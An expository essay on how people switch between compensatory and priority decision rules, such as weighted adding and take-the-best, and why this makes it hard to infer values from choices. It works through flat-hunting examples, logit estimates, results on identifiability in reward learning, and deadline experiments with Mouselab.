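# Switching Between Weighing and Priority Rules as a Problem for Inferring Preferences from Choices

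## Weighing rules, priority rules and the problem they pose

Most options that people choose between differ in several respects. For example, one job may pay more while another is closer to home. Decision researchers call these respects attributes, and they use the term decision rule, or strategy, for the procedure a person follows to get from the attributes to a choice. They sort the rules into two families, which can loosely be called weighing rules and priority rules. A weighing, or compensatory, rule lets strengths on some attributes make up for a weakness on another, as when good pay makes up for a long commute. Under a priority, or noncompensatory, rule, some weaknesses are decisive however good the option is on other attributes.

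People use both kinds of rule. Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1986), in *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making*, listed among the major findings of their field that the same person will use a compensatory rule on one occasion and a noncompensatory rule on another, depending on factors such as the time available and the number of options. This is a problem for any preference learner that tries to infer what people value from what they choose, whether it is an economist with sales records or a program that recommends films. The learner sees only the choices, and an attribute that always decides them may be what the person cares about most or merely what the person had time to look at.

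### One pair of flats, four rules

Suppose someone is looking for a flat and cares about three things, each of which a flat either has or lacks. A short walk to work has importance 4, a quiet street 3 and a balcony 2. Option A has only the short walk. Option B has the quiet street and the balcony but is far from work.

Under weighted adding (WADD), the person multiplies each attribute value by its importance, adds the results and takes the option with the highest sum. With 1 for yes and 0 for no, A scores 4 and B scores 3 + 2 = 5, so the person takes B. Under tallying, also known as equal weighting, the person ignores importance and counts the attributes that favour each option. Two favour B and one favours A, so the person again takes B. Under take-the-best (TTB), the person goes through the attributes from most to least important and chooses by the first one on which the options differ.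 Here that is the walk to work, so the person takes A.

Elimination by aspects, which the psychologist Amos Tversky published in 1972, is a probabilistic procedure. Kohli and Jedidi (2015) set it out exactly in *Error Theory for Elimination by Aspects*. At each stage, the person considers only the attributes that some, but not all, of the remaining options have. One of these attributes comes to mind, with a probability equal to its importance divided by their total importance. The person eliminates every option without it and repeats the process until one option is left. The choice between the two flats takes one stage. The person chooses A if the short walk comes to mind, which has probability 4/(4 + 3 + 2) = 4/9, and B if the quiet street (3/9) or the balcony (2/9) does.

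| Rule | How the person uses the numbers 4, 3 and 2 | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted adding | as multipliers | B (5 against 4) |
| Tallying | not at all | B (2 against 1) |
| Take-the-best | for their order only | A |
| Elimination by aspects | as odds of coming to mind | A with probability 4/9, B with 5/9 |

The person cares about the same things to the same degree in every row, and changing only the rule reverses the choice.

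In Tversky's view, which Kohli and Jedidi quote, the choice at any given moment is fully determined, and probabilities such as the 4/9 reflect the different states of mind a person is in at different moments, not carelessness. Someone who takes A on Monday and B on Tuesday may have followed the same rule with the same weights on both days. Elimination by aspects also differs from ordinary statistical models in how the probabilities change when options are added. Kohli and Jedidi work through an example from the economist Gérard Debreu, in which a record buyer who likes Beethoven and Debussy about equally is choosing among one Debussy suite and two near-identical recordings of a Beethoven symphony. Under elimination by aspects, the Debussy keeps its chance of roughly one half, and the two Beethoven recordings share the rest. In a logit model, where the chance of choosing an option depends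 on its advantage in value over the others, three equally good records would each have a one-third chance.

The name "elimination by aspects" covers more than one procedure, though. In the computer simulations of Payne and colleagues, the chooser goes through the attributes in strict order of importance and drops every option that falls below a cut-off. With this version, the flat-hunter takes A every time.

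### Dictionaries, thresholds and cut-offs

Take-the-best is a lexicographic rule, meaning that it orders options the way a dictionary orders words, by the first letter and then by the second only if the first letters are the same. Ties are common when attributes are yes/no, so later attributes can still affect the choice. But ties almost never happen on a finely graded attribute such as rent, and someone who put rent first and strictly followed a lexicographic rule would choose a flat that was one euro a month cheaper regardless of everything else about it.

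Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, studied the lexicographic semiorder, a version that ignores small differences on the more important attribute. His example is an employer who values intelligence far above experience but knows that test scores are unreliable. If two applicants differ by more than 3 IQ points, the employer chooses the one with the higher score; otherwise, the employer chooses the one with more experience. The rule sounds sensible, but it can produce circular preferences. This happens with three applicants if the second and third each score 2 points higher than the one before but have somewhat less experience. The first beats the second on experience, the second beats the third on experience, and the third beats the first on intelligence.

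Tversky looked for such circles with five gambles, ranging from a 7/24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of winning $4.00. He showed the prizes as figures but the chances only as the black part of a disc, so that small differences in chance were hard to see. He gave eighteen Harvard students a preliminary test and invited back the eight whose answers hinted at the pattern. Six of the eight then tended to choose by the prize when two gambles were neighbours in the series and by the chance of winning when they were far apart. One of them described doing this. An observer would have concluded that this student cared about the size of the prize after seeing only the neighbouring pairs, but about the odds after seeing only the distant pairs.

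Since Tversky picked his participants for the pattern, his experiment does not show how common it is, and he did not claim that it does. Researchers even dispute whether such circles exist. *Transitivity of preferences* (2011) re-examined his data and those of more than twenty other studies and concluded that unambiguous evidence for intransitive preferences was still lacking.

Another way to give some attributes a veto is a conjunctive cut-off, which rejects any option that falls below a minimum on any attribute. A person who takes the first option to pass is satisficing, a term that goes back to Herbert Simon. Simon started this line of research in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), where he objected that there was no evidence that people facing choices of any complexity perform the calculations economic theory ascribed to them. He proposed simpler procedures that a limited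 mind could carry out. In one of them, a house seller regards $15,000 as an acceptable price and sorts all offers into satisfactory and unsatisfactory ones.

People can also use the rules in sequence. Payne and colleagues simulated a rule that starts with elimination by aspects and switches to weighted adding once three or fewer options remain, because earlier studies had observed people doing this. A single purchase may therefore involve a priority stage followed by a weighing stage, neither of which appears on the receipt.

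### How a rule can pass for a value

A and B are a conflict pair, meaning a pair of options for which take-the-best and weighted adding give opposite answers. Such pairs can be rare. Three yes/no attributes allow eight flats and twenty-eight pairs, and with the weights 4, 3 and 2, the two rules disagree only on A and B. Experimenters therefore have to choose options that put the rules in conflict. Scheibehenne, Rieskamp and Wagenmakers (2013), in *Testing Adaptive Toolbox Models*, note that researchers commonly design the options so that the candidate rules make different predictions.

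Even a conflict pair would not settle which rule a person uses, because people make execution errors. An execution error is a choice that departs from the person's own rule. Scheibehenne and colleagues model it as a fixed probability that the person chooses at random. If that probability is 0.2, a weighted adder whose rule favors flat B will still choose flat A one time in ten, since half of the random choices will be B.

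A choice depends on the person's values, the rule they use and error. Both the rule and error may depend on task conditions (features of the situation rather than of the person's values), such as a deadline, the number of options and attributes, how difficult or expensive it is to get information, and the layout of the page. Pachur (2022), in *Strategy selection in decisions from givens*, found that people who used a compensatory rule made many execution errors when each option had eight attributes instead of four.

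Suppose the flat-hunter sometimes faces a deadline. On a free afternoon, this person adds up the weights and takes B. When the agent wants an answer within the minute, the person decides by the distance to work and takes A. An observer who assumes weighted adding on both days, and who holds the other two weights at 3 and 2, has to conclude that the weight on a short walk has risen from below 5 to above it, when it was 4 throughout. This is a confound, meaning that two possible causes vary together and the data cannot show which of them produced the effect. An observer who has only seen the person in a hurry has no change in choices to raise suspicion. That observer will take the short walk to be the person's main concern and keep recommending noisy flats near the office to someone who, given an hour, would turn them down.

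A correct prediction can also hide the mistake. The Psychonomic Society's *Weighting or besting?* describes a conference organiser choosing between two hotels on four attributes, weighted 10, 6, 3 and 1. The hotels tied on the first attribute. Hotel B was 2 points better on the second, and Hotel A was 5 points better on each of the others, so weighted adding favours A by −12 + 15 + 5 = 8, while take-the-best favours B. The organiser chose A, as weighted adding predicts, but the reason given was that only A was adequate on every attribute. That is a cut-off rule, and in the next city it could well have led to a different choice from weighted adding.

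### Priority as a value and priority as a shortcut

Some priority rules express a person's values. A vegetarian who checks a dish for meat first, and reads no further if it has any, would not accept it for a lower price or a better cook. The hurried flat-hunter also stops at the first attribute, but only to save time. Enough quiet and a good enough balcony would make up for the walk, and by this person's own weights, the quiet and balcony on offer already do.

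When they choose, someone who is not looking at option B's advantages can be impossible to tell apart from someone who does not care about them. Adding more advantages to B will not help, because neither person will respond to them. They differ in what they would do with more time and in whether they would regret the choice on learning what B offered.

Payne and colleagues used simulations to make the idea of a shortcut precise. They scored each rule's accuracy on a scale where weighted adding gets 1 and random choice gets 0, and measured effort by counting elementary steps such as reading a value or comparing two. When a few attributes carried most of the weight, the lexicographic rule scored about 0.9 with about 40 per cent of the effort of weighted adding. With a limit of 50 steps, weighted adding fell as low as 0.2 in one environment, and elimination by aspects was the most accurate rule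 in three environments out of four. A person with compensatory values would therefore serve them better under a tight deadline by acting as if one attribute had priority. Simon had made a similar point about his house seller, who treats offers of $16,000 and $25,000 as equally satisfactory. The seller may still prefer the higher offer, but use this crude division because offers arrive one at a time or because it approximates a finer scale of value well enough.

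Birnbaum (2010) tested priority dominance, the property that once an attribute with priority has decided a choice, no change in the other attributes should reverse it. In four studies of choices between gambles, people systematically violated this property, and most of them combined the attributes. These results count against strict priority in either sense, at least for gambles. They are weaker evidence about choices involving meat, religion or a child's safety, where people have more reason to refuse a trade than they do over a few dollars.

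Walasek and Brown (2023) object to the idea that a person has a hidden set of weights. They argue that there is no universal scale of value, that everyday choice is full of values with no common measure, and that people can compare options only in relation to a particular goal or motive they have at the time. If they are right, the weights 4, 3 and 2 do not describe anything real in some cases, and a person using a simple priority rule in those cases is not shortening a weighted sum. The weights are still useful for showing what a change of rule can do by itself. However, whether a given person has such weights is an empirical question, and a learner that takes them for granted assumes part of what it is supposed to infer.

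### Liking one thing more and judging which is more

The same rules apply to preference tasks, such as choosing which ring you like better, and to inference tasks, such as judging which diamond is worth more. Only inference tasks have a correct answer. In these tasks, researchers call the attributes "cues".

Take-the-best comes from the study of inference. Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996) introduced it in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way* with questions such as whether Hamburg or Cologne has more inhabitants. Someone who has heard of only one of the two cities picks that one. If they know both, they go through the cues in order of validity, roughly how reliably each one indicates the larger city, and stop at the first cue on which the cities differ, such as having a football team in the top league. In a simulation, this procedure matched or beat multiple regression and the other procedures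 tested in speed and accuracy. A priority rule can therefore do well at inference for reasons unrelated to anyone's values.

Most experiments on take-the-best have studied only inference. Those that Pachur reviews include judging which of two insects is more poisonous and which house a burglar is likelier to break into. Such tasks are very useful for studying rules because every participant wants the right answer, so if a deadline changes the responses, a change in what people want is an unlikely explanation. For the same reason, the results do not automatically apply to values. The weights in an inference task are facts about insects or cities, which a participant can learn or get wrong, whereas those in a preference task are facts about the participant, and a deadline could conceivably change them along with the rule.

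Bröder and Newell (2008), in *Challenging some common beliefs*, suggest that the two tasks involve similar mental processes, or at least similar principles, because they have the same formal structure and people adjust to the demands of the situation in both. It is therefore reasonable to expect shoppers in a hurry to simplify much as people judging insects in a hurry do. But this doesn't show whether a particular shopper who always buys the cheapest product is simplifying at all.

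Some experiments fall in between. In the study behind the hotel example, participants chose between fictional job candidates, seemingly a matter of taste, but the experimenters told them how much each quality counted. In his second experiment, Tversky asked students which applicants they would admit to college and told them beforehand that intellectual ability would naturally be the most important factor. Students who put intellect first were therefore at least partly following instructions.

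## What choices alone can and cannot show

For some weights, take-the-best and weighted adding agree on every pair of options. If the flat-hunter's weights were 4, 2 and 1 instead of 4, 3 and 2, flat A, which has only the short walk, would still score 4, but flat B, with its quiet street and balcony, would drop from 5 to 3. Weighted adding would then pick A, as take-the-best does, and A and B were the only pair on which the rules disagreed.

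### Steep weights

Take-the-best and weighted adding also pick the same option with any number of yes/no attributes, provided each weight is larger than the sum of all the lower ones. Take-the-best picks the option that has the first attribute on which the two differ, and that attribute adds its full weight to the option's score. The other option can gain at most the sum of the lower weights, which is smaller, so weighted adding picks the same option. Laura Martignon and Ulrich Hoffrage published this result in 2002. *One-Reason Decision Making* (Gigerenzer, Martignon and colleagues, 2008) restates it and calls such weights noncompensatory.

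Suppose an observer has seen the flat-hunter choose in all twenty-eight pairs and has worked out the order of the three attributes. If the person is adding, these choices can also reveal whether the walk outweighs the quiet street and the balcony together, but nothing more about the weights. Weights of 6, 3 and 2 produce the same choices as weights of 1,000, 3 and 2. Someone whose weights are 4, 3 and 2 would also make these choices if they used take-the-best.

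It still matters which of these is true, because by their own weights, a person with 6, 3 and 2 gains a point by taking A over B, and a person with 4, 3 and 2 loses one. Their choices can also differ when an option gains a new feature. If B also had a garden with a weight of 2, the adder with 6, 3 and 2 would switch to B, by 7 to 6, while the person using take-the-best would stay with A.

Weights that reproduce a priority order must become much more unequal as the number of attributes grows. The top weight must be more than twice the lowest with three attributes, and more than 64 times the lowest with eight. *On lexicographic approximations of integer programs* (2016) notes that in every known set of weights that reproduces a priority order, the largest weight grows at least in proportion to 2ⁿ, where n is the number of attributes. An observer might reasonably doubt that anyone cares 64 times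 as much about one feature of a flat as about another, and conclude that a person who follows a long priority list is not adding up weighted attributes. But that conclusion depends on the observer's own belief about what people value, which does not come from the choices.

The rules also often agree when the weights are not steep. In *Linear Decision Rule as Aspiration for Simple Decision Heuristics*, Şimşek compared them on 51 real datasets from fields such as medicine, sports and economics. When all attributes were yes/no, on average only 17 per cent of the fitted linear models had noncompensatory weights. Yet in the median dataset, the first attribute that separated two objects pointed to the same object as the full weighted sum in 96 per cent of pairs. With the original numerical attributes, the figure was 85 per cent.

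One reason is that an object is often at least as good as its rival on every attribute, so any sensible rule picks it. Another is that an object's lead on the more important attributes is often large enough to make up for its losses on the less important ones. Şimşek compares two piles of coins. The first has 6 one-dollar, 4 fifty-cent and 2 ten-cent coins, and the second has 3, 5 and 1 of each. The second pile has more fifty-cent coins, but the first has more dollars, more coins of fifty cents and up, and more coins overall. The first pile must therefore be worth more as long as a dollar is worth more than fifty cents and fifty cents is worth more than ten.

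These datasets are about predicting facts, and shopping may be different. If it is similar, the rules would predict different choices in between one in twenty-five and one in seven of the pairs a preference learner observes in ordinary purchases. Execution errors could easily be as common as these differences.

### Attributes that come in degrees

The proof works because yes/no attributes limit how much an option can gain from the lower-priority attributes. Suppose someone gives strict priority to a shorter walk and only then looks at floor space. An analyst tries to reproduce this with a weight of 100 per minute saved and 1 per square metre. A flat that is a minute farther away but 101 square metres larger then scores higher, although the person would reject it. If the analyst raises the first weight to 1,000, the same error occurs with a flat 1,001 square metres larger. For any two weights,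 some amount of floor space outweighs a minute, so if floor space has no upper limit, no finite weights will work.

Real flats differ in size by only a limited amount. If the difference is never more than 200 square metres and the person counts the walk in whole minutes, a weight of 201 per minute is enough for the shorter walk always to win. *Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Motion Planning with Asymptotic Pareto Optimality* (Razzaq, Theurkauf and colleagues, 2026) gives a general method for setting such weights when attributes are scored in whole numbers. For three attributes scored from 0 to 10, the weights are 121, 11 and 1. One point on the first attribute then adds 121 to the total, and the other two attributes together can add at most 120.

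A limited range does not help if the first attribute can vary by arbitrarily small amounts, because some difference in walking time will always be small enough for floor space to outweigh. Razzaq and colleagues, who work on planning routes for robots, prove that no scoring formula can reproduce a strict priority order for continuous attributes. The standard argument is that, for every possible walking time, the formula must score a flat with a balcony higher than the same flat without one, which leaves a gap between the two scores. The gaps for different walking times cannot overlap, since a flat with a shorter walk must score higher whether or not it has a balcony. Each gap would therefore have to contain a different fraction, which is impossible because there are more possible walking times than fractions.

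This argument does not let an observer prove strict priority from sales records. Any finite list of choices has a smallest difference on the first attribute and a largest difference on the others, so a large enough weight on the first attribute would produce the same choices. The argument does suggest an experiment that tests whether a person ever switches as the difference on the first attribute shrinks and the other option offers more on the rest. Someone who adds with fixed weights will eventually switch, while someone with a strict priority never will.

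But a switch does not prove that the person is adding. Someone using Tversky's lexicographic semiorder, which ignores small differences on the top attribute, would switch too. Razzaq and colleagues build a similar tolerance into their robot planner because two routes almost never tie exactly, so without it the second objective would almost never count. To distinguish adding from a semiorder, the experimenter has to keep the difference on the top attribute large enough to matter and raise only the other attribute.

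Shoppers seldom face choices that would separate strict priority from weighing. Goswami, Mitra and Sen (2021), in *A characterization of lexicographic preferences*, point out that strict priority looks unreasonable mainly when products differ very little on the top attribute, and that they often differ by more than that. In their example, one Samsung phone costs $479.99 and has 64 GB of storage, while another costs $599.99 and has 128 GB. A buyer who always takes the cheaper phone may put strict priority on price or may think $120 is too much for the extra storage.

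Some people who always choose by one attribute care about nothing else, while others care about the rest but put it second. Choices can distinguish the two groups, because when two options tie on the top attribute, only the second group will prefer the one that is better on the others. Researchers who run choice experiments on health care sometimes delete answers that look lexicographic, which removes the people for whom this check would be most useful.

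### How a change of rule looks to a logit model

Suppose the flat-hunter again has weights of 4, 3 and 2, uses take-the-best for 70 per cent of hurried choices and 10 per cent of calm ones, uses weighted adding for the rest, and never makes an execution error. Over many choices from pairs like A and B, the flat-hunter would take A 70 per cent of the time when hurried and 10 per cent when calm.

Suppose an analyst fits a logit model, which assumes that the person always weighs the attributes, but with some noise. If d is A's advantage in value over B, the model predicts that the person chooses A with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ). The analyst can therefore estimate d as ln(P/(1 − P)), where P is the share of choices that went to A. Here d is the weight on the walk minus the combined weight on the quiet street and the balcony.

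| Choices in the data | Share taking A | Estimated advantage of A | Weight on the walk, if the others are 3 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried | 70% | ln(0.7/0.3) = +0.85 | 5.85 |
| Calm | 10% | ln(0.1/0.9) = −2.20 | 2.80 |
| Both, in equal numbers | 40% | ln(0.4/0.6) = −0.41 | 4.59 |

By the person's own weights, A's advantage is 4 − 5 = −1 in every row. The size of the estimates is partly a matter of convention, because a logit model measures value only relative to the noise in the choices. Their sign, however, shows which features matter more, and it flips. The analyst concludes from the hurried choices that a short walk matters more than quiet and a balcony together, and from the calm choices that it matters less.

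The pooled estimate has the right sign only because of the mix of hurried and unhurried choices in the data. If more than two thirds of the choices are hurried, the sign turns positive, and at 90 per cent the estimate is +0.58. An analyst would therefore infer different values from the records of a website used mostly during lunch breaks than from those of a website people browse on Sundays.

More data makes the analyst more certain of the wrong conclusion. The standard error of the +0.85 is about 0.22 with 100 hurried choices and about 0.02 with 10,000. Adding a term for the deadline doesn't help either. The model then fits both shares exactly, but the gap of 3.04 between the two estimates appears as a change in how much the person cares about the walk.

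According to the summary in *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025), Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate showed in 2022 that an observer who assumes logit (or Boltzmann) choice can count on identifying the best course of action only if people take the best action more often than any other. The calm flat-hunter meets this condition, unlike the hurried one.

A mixture model, which allows for several rules and estimates the share of each, would describe this person correctly, but it would fit the choices of a second, different flat-hunter equally well. The second flat-hunter always adds and never makes an error, but puts a weight of 6 on the walk on 70 per cent of hurried occasions and 10 per cent of calm ones, and a weight of 4 the rest of the time. Weights of 6, 3 and 2 are noncompensatory, so when the weight on the walk is 6, this person chooses exactly as take-the-best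 would. The two flat-hunters make the same choices, equally often, in all twenty-eight pairs, so no statistical method can use those choices to tell them apart.

### Any values fit any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a much more general version of this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function, which stands for the person's values, and a planner, which turns those values into behaviour and includes every bias and shortcut. They then assume the observer knows what the person does in every situation, which is more than any real observer could know.

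Even an observer who knows all of a person's behaviour can attribute any values to that person. For any reward function, there is a planner that produces the observed behaviour regardless of that function. The flat-hunter might love noise and hate balconies but have a planner whose choices don't depend on those preferences. More observation cannot rule this out. Drawing on a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann add that playing safe does not work either. Whatever an assistant does, there are some possible values by which it falls short by at least half as much as the worst possible assistant would.

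Most of the paper argues that an observer cannot dismiss silly hypotheses, such as the noise-lover, just by preferring simpler ones. It measures simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. By that measure, some of the silliest explanations are among the simplest. One is that the person values nothing and just behaves this way. Another is that the person's only value is to do whatever they in fact do. A few extra lines of code can turn any sensible explanation into either of these, so their programs can never be much longer than the sensible explanation's.

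Reversing every sign gives another explanation, in which the flat-hunter dislikes short walks, quiet and balconies and always picks what they like least. It predicts the same behaviour and is almost exactly as simple as the sensible explanation.

The claim that the sensible explanation is longer than the silly ones has weaker support. Armstrong and Mindermann point out how much detail an account of human bias needs, such as why an irrelevant number sways what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This shows that the sensible explanation is long, but not that a shorter one would produce the same behaviour, since the behaviour is complicated too. They call this part a conjecture, and their case doesn't depend on it. Even if the rival explanations are only about as short, a preference for brevity gives the observer little reason to choose one over another, and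 the values these explanations attribute to the person range from the right ones to their exact opposite.

The two flat-hunters are a more ordinary case of the same thing. One has two rules and one set of weights, and the other has one rule and two sets of weights, so it is hard to see how simplicity could be a reason to choose one description over the other.

### What added assumptions buy

People can work out what others want, and they often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. They call these "normative assumptions" because they concern what counts as acting reasonably on one's values, and hope that a few simple ones will be enough.

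The most common assumption is that people choose as well as they can. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, find it in both fields they survey, one in economics and one in machine learning. Even with this assumption, several reward functions can explain the same behaviour. An observer can remove most of the ambiguity by watching perfect choosers in enough different environments, but this is not enough for imperfect choosers, to whom Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies.

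A second approach is to assume that people use a particular shortcut. *Probabilistic Formulation of the Take The Best Heuristic* (Peltola, Jokinen and Kaski, 2019) turns take-the-best into a statistical model and uses it in a simulation to correct for biased feedback about preferences. How well this approach works depends on how closely the assumed shortcut matches the one people use.

Schwarzer and colleagues avoid guessing by collecting behaviour on tasks where the values are already known and training a program to infer values directly from behaviour. For the flats, an experimenter could pay people by a published formula, with values of sometimes 4, 3 and 2 points and sometimes 6, 3 and 2, and watch them choose with and without a deadline. If everyone switched rules as the flat-hunter does, people would choose A under the first formula in 70 per cent of hurried choices and 10 per cent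 of calm ones. Under the second, they would choose A every time, because both rules favour it. The program could then recognise the 70/10 pattern elsewhere. The method requires people to behave the same way in training and in use, so it would fail if they handled a payment formula differently from their own wishes, or if all the training took place without deadlines.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of theorems that make it especially clear how much depends on the assumption. The chooser is still finding out what they like, as a film viewer does by trying several genres. The observer sees which films the viewer chooses but not how much the viewer enjoys each one. The paper considers two assumptions about such a person.

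The first is that the chooser has "no regret", meaning that their average loss per choice, compared with taking the best option every time, shrinks towards zero. The observer can then do nearly as well as the chooser by copying their latest choice. But in general, the observer can learn only which option is best. To prove this, Abdel Sadek and colleagues imagine someone who picks the same option every time. This person may like only that option or may like all of them equally, and whatever the observer guesses will be badly wrong in at least one of the two cases, however many choices they see.

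The second assumption is that the person follows a logit model and that their estimates of how much they like each option gradually become correct. The observer can then recover all the values, up to a constant, because how often someone chooses an option they like less shows how much less they like it. For two options, the difference in value is ln(P/(1 − P)), where P is the probability of choosing the first, divided by a number that measures how closely the person's choices follow their values. The observer has to know this number.

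This is the same formula that gave +0.85 for the hurried flat-hunter. The theorem is correct, but the flat-hunter does not satisfy its assumption, because taking A in a hurry is not a noisy attempt at weighing. The flat-hunter also fails the first assumption, losing a point on 70 per cent of hurried choices between A and B and never improving. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge the general problem that a perfect logit chooser would have to estimate the value of every option perfectly, which people with limited time and attention cannot do.

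An observer who cannot justify any single assumption can still act cautiously. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) propose listing all the values that remain plausible and choosing the option with the best worst-case result across them. If the flat-hunter's weights could be either 4, 3 and 2 or 6, 3 and 2, a flat with both a short walk and a quiet street is a good recommendation in either case. But this only works if something has already shortened the list, because no recommendation is safe while the list still includes a preference for noise.

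### Holding values fixed

For the problem of shortcuts, the key assumption is that a person's values stay the same while task conditions vary. This rules out the case of the second flat-hunter, whose weights changed with the deadline. If the weights are fixed, something else must explain why the same person takes A 70 per cent of the time in a hurry and 10 per cent of the time at leisure. Random execution errors alone cannot explain this, since they can pull a share towards 50 per cent but not past it.

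With the assumption and a short list of possible rules, we can also infer whether the walk matters more to the person than quiet and a balcony together. Suppose the person uses only take-the-best and weighted adding, and any errors are random picks. If the walk mattered more than the other two attributes combined, both rules would favour A, and A's share could never fall below half. A's calm share is 10 per cent, so quiet and a balcony together matter more.

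This inference depends on which rules are on the list. A person with weights of 6, 3 and 2 who switched to tallying when calm would also take B, because B has two attributes and A has one. To rule this out, the observer needs another pair, such as a flat with only the short walk against a flat with only the quiet street. Someone who adds the weights would take the walk, but someone who tallies would have to guess, because each flat has one attribute.

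The assumption could be false for several reasons. A deadline may come with a real change in what someone needs. A person may be flat-hunting in a hurry because they have just started a demanding job, and for the next year a short walk may be worth more to them than a balcony. The hurried and calm choices may also come from different people, or from the same people at different stages. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' film viewer is still learning, and similarly, a flat-hunter who chooses quickly in the first week and slowly in the fourth may have found out in between that noise keeps them awake.

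People may also have no settled values to hold fixed, as Walasek and Brown suggest. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people describe their own values differently depending on something as trivial as the order of the questions. If a deadline can have the same effect, the question of which weights lay behind the hurried choice may have no answer.

An experimenter can deal with some of this by assigning deadlines at random and varying their order, so that hurried and calm choices come from comparable people at comparable stages. But random assignment cannot rule out that the deadline itself changes what people want. Among the eight flats, such a change can produce exactly the same choices as a change of rule, so evidence against it must come from outside those choices.

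## Experiments in which people must search for information

Besides people's choices, the information they look at before choosing is evidence of which rule they use. Someone who adds up weighted attributes needs to know every attribute of every option, while someone using take-the-best can stop at the first attribute on which the options differ. Psychologists therefore hide the attributes, sell them or have participants memorize them, so that getting each fact takes time, money or effort. Much of the evidence that people shift to priority and elimination rules comes from such experiments.

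Most of these experiments record both how a person searches and what they choose. The search record shows how much the person looked at, for how long and in what order. Reading everything about one option before turning to the next suggests weighted adding, while comparing all the options on one attribute before moving to another suggests take-the-best or elimination by aspects. But the search record does not show how the person used the information. The choice record shows only which option the person took, and a preference learner usually has only this record.

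### More options

In an experiment published in 1976, John Payne had people choose among apartments and varied the number of apartments and the number of attributes describing each one. He tracked which facts they looked up and had them think aloud. When there were two apartments, participants weighed one against the other. When there were more, they began by eliminating apartments that failed on some attribute, then weighed the few that remained. People who eliminate options this way look up many facts about some options and few about others, and this pattern is visible in a record of their search.

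According to Payne's 1982 review, *Contingent Decision Behavior*, 17 of the 18 participants in the 1976 experiment switched to simpler rules when there were more options, but only 14 of 25 did in a 1978 experiment by Payne and Braunstein. Payne found no sign in 1976 that adding attributes changed people's rules, and Olshavsky (1979) found that people kept their rule but became more selective about which attributes they used. *The Effects of Task Size and Similarity on the Decision Behavior*, a study of bank loan officers, points out that most such studies involved consumers making purchases.

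Johnson and Meyer (1984), in *Compensatory Choice Models of Noncompensatory Processes*, fitted a logit model, which is a weighing model, to people's choices among apartments in sets of different sizes. They also collected participants' accounts of how they chose. The estimated weights changed with the size of the set, much as theory predicted for a weighing model fitted to people who are eliminating options. Johnson and Meyer also expected the model to predict choices less accurately when people were eliminating, but the data did not support this. An analyst who relied on predictive accuracy to detect a wrong model would not have noticed that the weights partly reflected the number of apartments on offer.

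A large number of options does not always lead to elimination. Russo and Rosen recorded people's eye movements as they chose among six used cars, so participants could glance at a fact instead of having to uncover it. The participants mostly compared the cars in pairs, and did not use the sequence of pairs to eliminate cars one after another. Payne's study used apartments instead of cars and differed in other ways too, but this result makes it harder to attribute the elimination Payne saw to the number of options alone.

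### Deadlines

Payne and colleagues followed the simulations described earlier with two experiments on deadlines, and a journal version appeared in 1988. Students at Duke University chose among four gambles at a time. Each gamble had four possible payoffs, between $0.01 and $9.99. The four probabilities were the same for every gamble in the set, so they worked like attribute weights that everyone could look up. At the end, each student played one of their chosen gambles for real money.

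The program, Mouselab, hid the four probabilities and sixteen payoffs behind boxes. A box opened when the student moved the cursor into it and closed when the cursor left, so the student could see only one number at a time. Every student did some problems with a deadline and others without one, in random order. The deadline was 15 seconds for one group of sixteen students and 25 seconds for another group of ten. In pilot tests without a deadline, people had taken about 50 seconds.

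| Average per problem | No limit (16 students) | 15 seconds | No limit (10 students) | 25 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes opened, counting repeats | 35.0 | 16.7 | 37.3 | 23.2 |
| Seconds per opening | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Share of looking time spent on the likeliest outcome | 37% | 40% | 31% | 33% |
| Share of moves that compared options on one attribute | 61% | 64% | 50% | 50% |

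The last row is converted from an index that Payne and colleagues used, which runs from −1 if every move stays on the same attribute to +1 if every move stays on the same option. The 15-second deadline lowered this index from −0.22 to −0.28, a change just short of statistical significance. But people did divide their time among the attributes significantly more unevenly under the deadline.

From these results, Payne and colleagues suggest that people facing a deadline first speed up, then filter by concentrating on the most important facts, and change their rule only if that still isn't enough. The evidence for speeding up is strong in both groups. The evidence for a change of rule is much weaker because it depends mainly on a shift of three percentage points in one group and no shift in the other. Even without a deadline, the two groups differed by eleven points on the same measure.

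The gambles had a larger effect than the deadline. In some sets, the four probabilities were nearly equal, such as 0.22, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.28. In others, one outcome was far more likely than the rest, as with 0.03, 0.02, 0.09 and 0.86. In the 15-second experiment, the share of moves that compared options on one attribute was about 56 per cent for the even sets and 69 per cent for the uneven ones. Students thus searched more as take-the-best prescribes when one attribute carried most of the weight. Someone who looks mainly at the walk to work may likewise do so because it matters most to them, in which case the search pattern is a fair sign of what they care about.

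Payne and colleagues also scored the choices, giving 1 for the highest expected value (the sum of each payoff times its probability) and 0 for the average result of picking at random. In the first half of the session, students scored 0.63 without a time limit and 0.33 with a 15-second limit. In the second half, they scored 0.61 without the limit and 0.63 with it, although they still opened only about half as many boxes when hurried. Someone who saw only the second-half scores would not have guessed that the deadline changed how students searched.

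Other researchers found that deadlines did affect choices. Payne and colleagues cite two studies by Dan Zakay, one of them with Stuart Wooler, in which people under time pressure less often chose the option with the highest weighted sum. They may have changed their rule or made more execution errors. Payne's review also covers Ben Zur and Breznitz (1981), who had people choose between pairs of gambles. With little time, participants took fewer risks and spent more of their time looking at how much they could lose and how likely that was. A preference learner would infer from the choices that these people had become more afraid of losing. They may instead have seen less information about what they could win. The search record does not show which explanation is right, because people who have become more afraid of losing would also look at the losses first.

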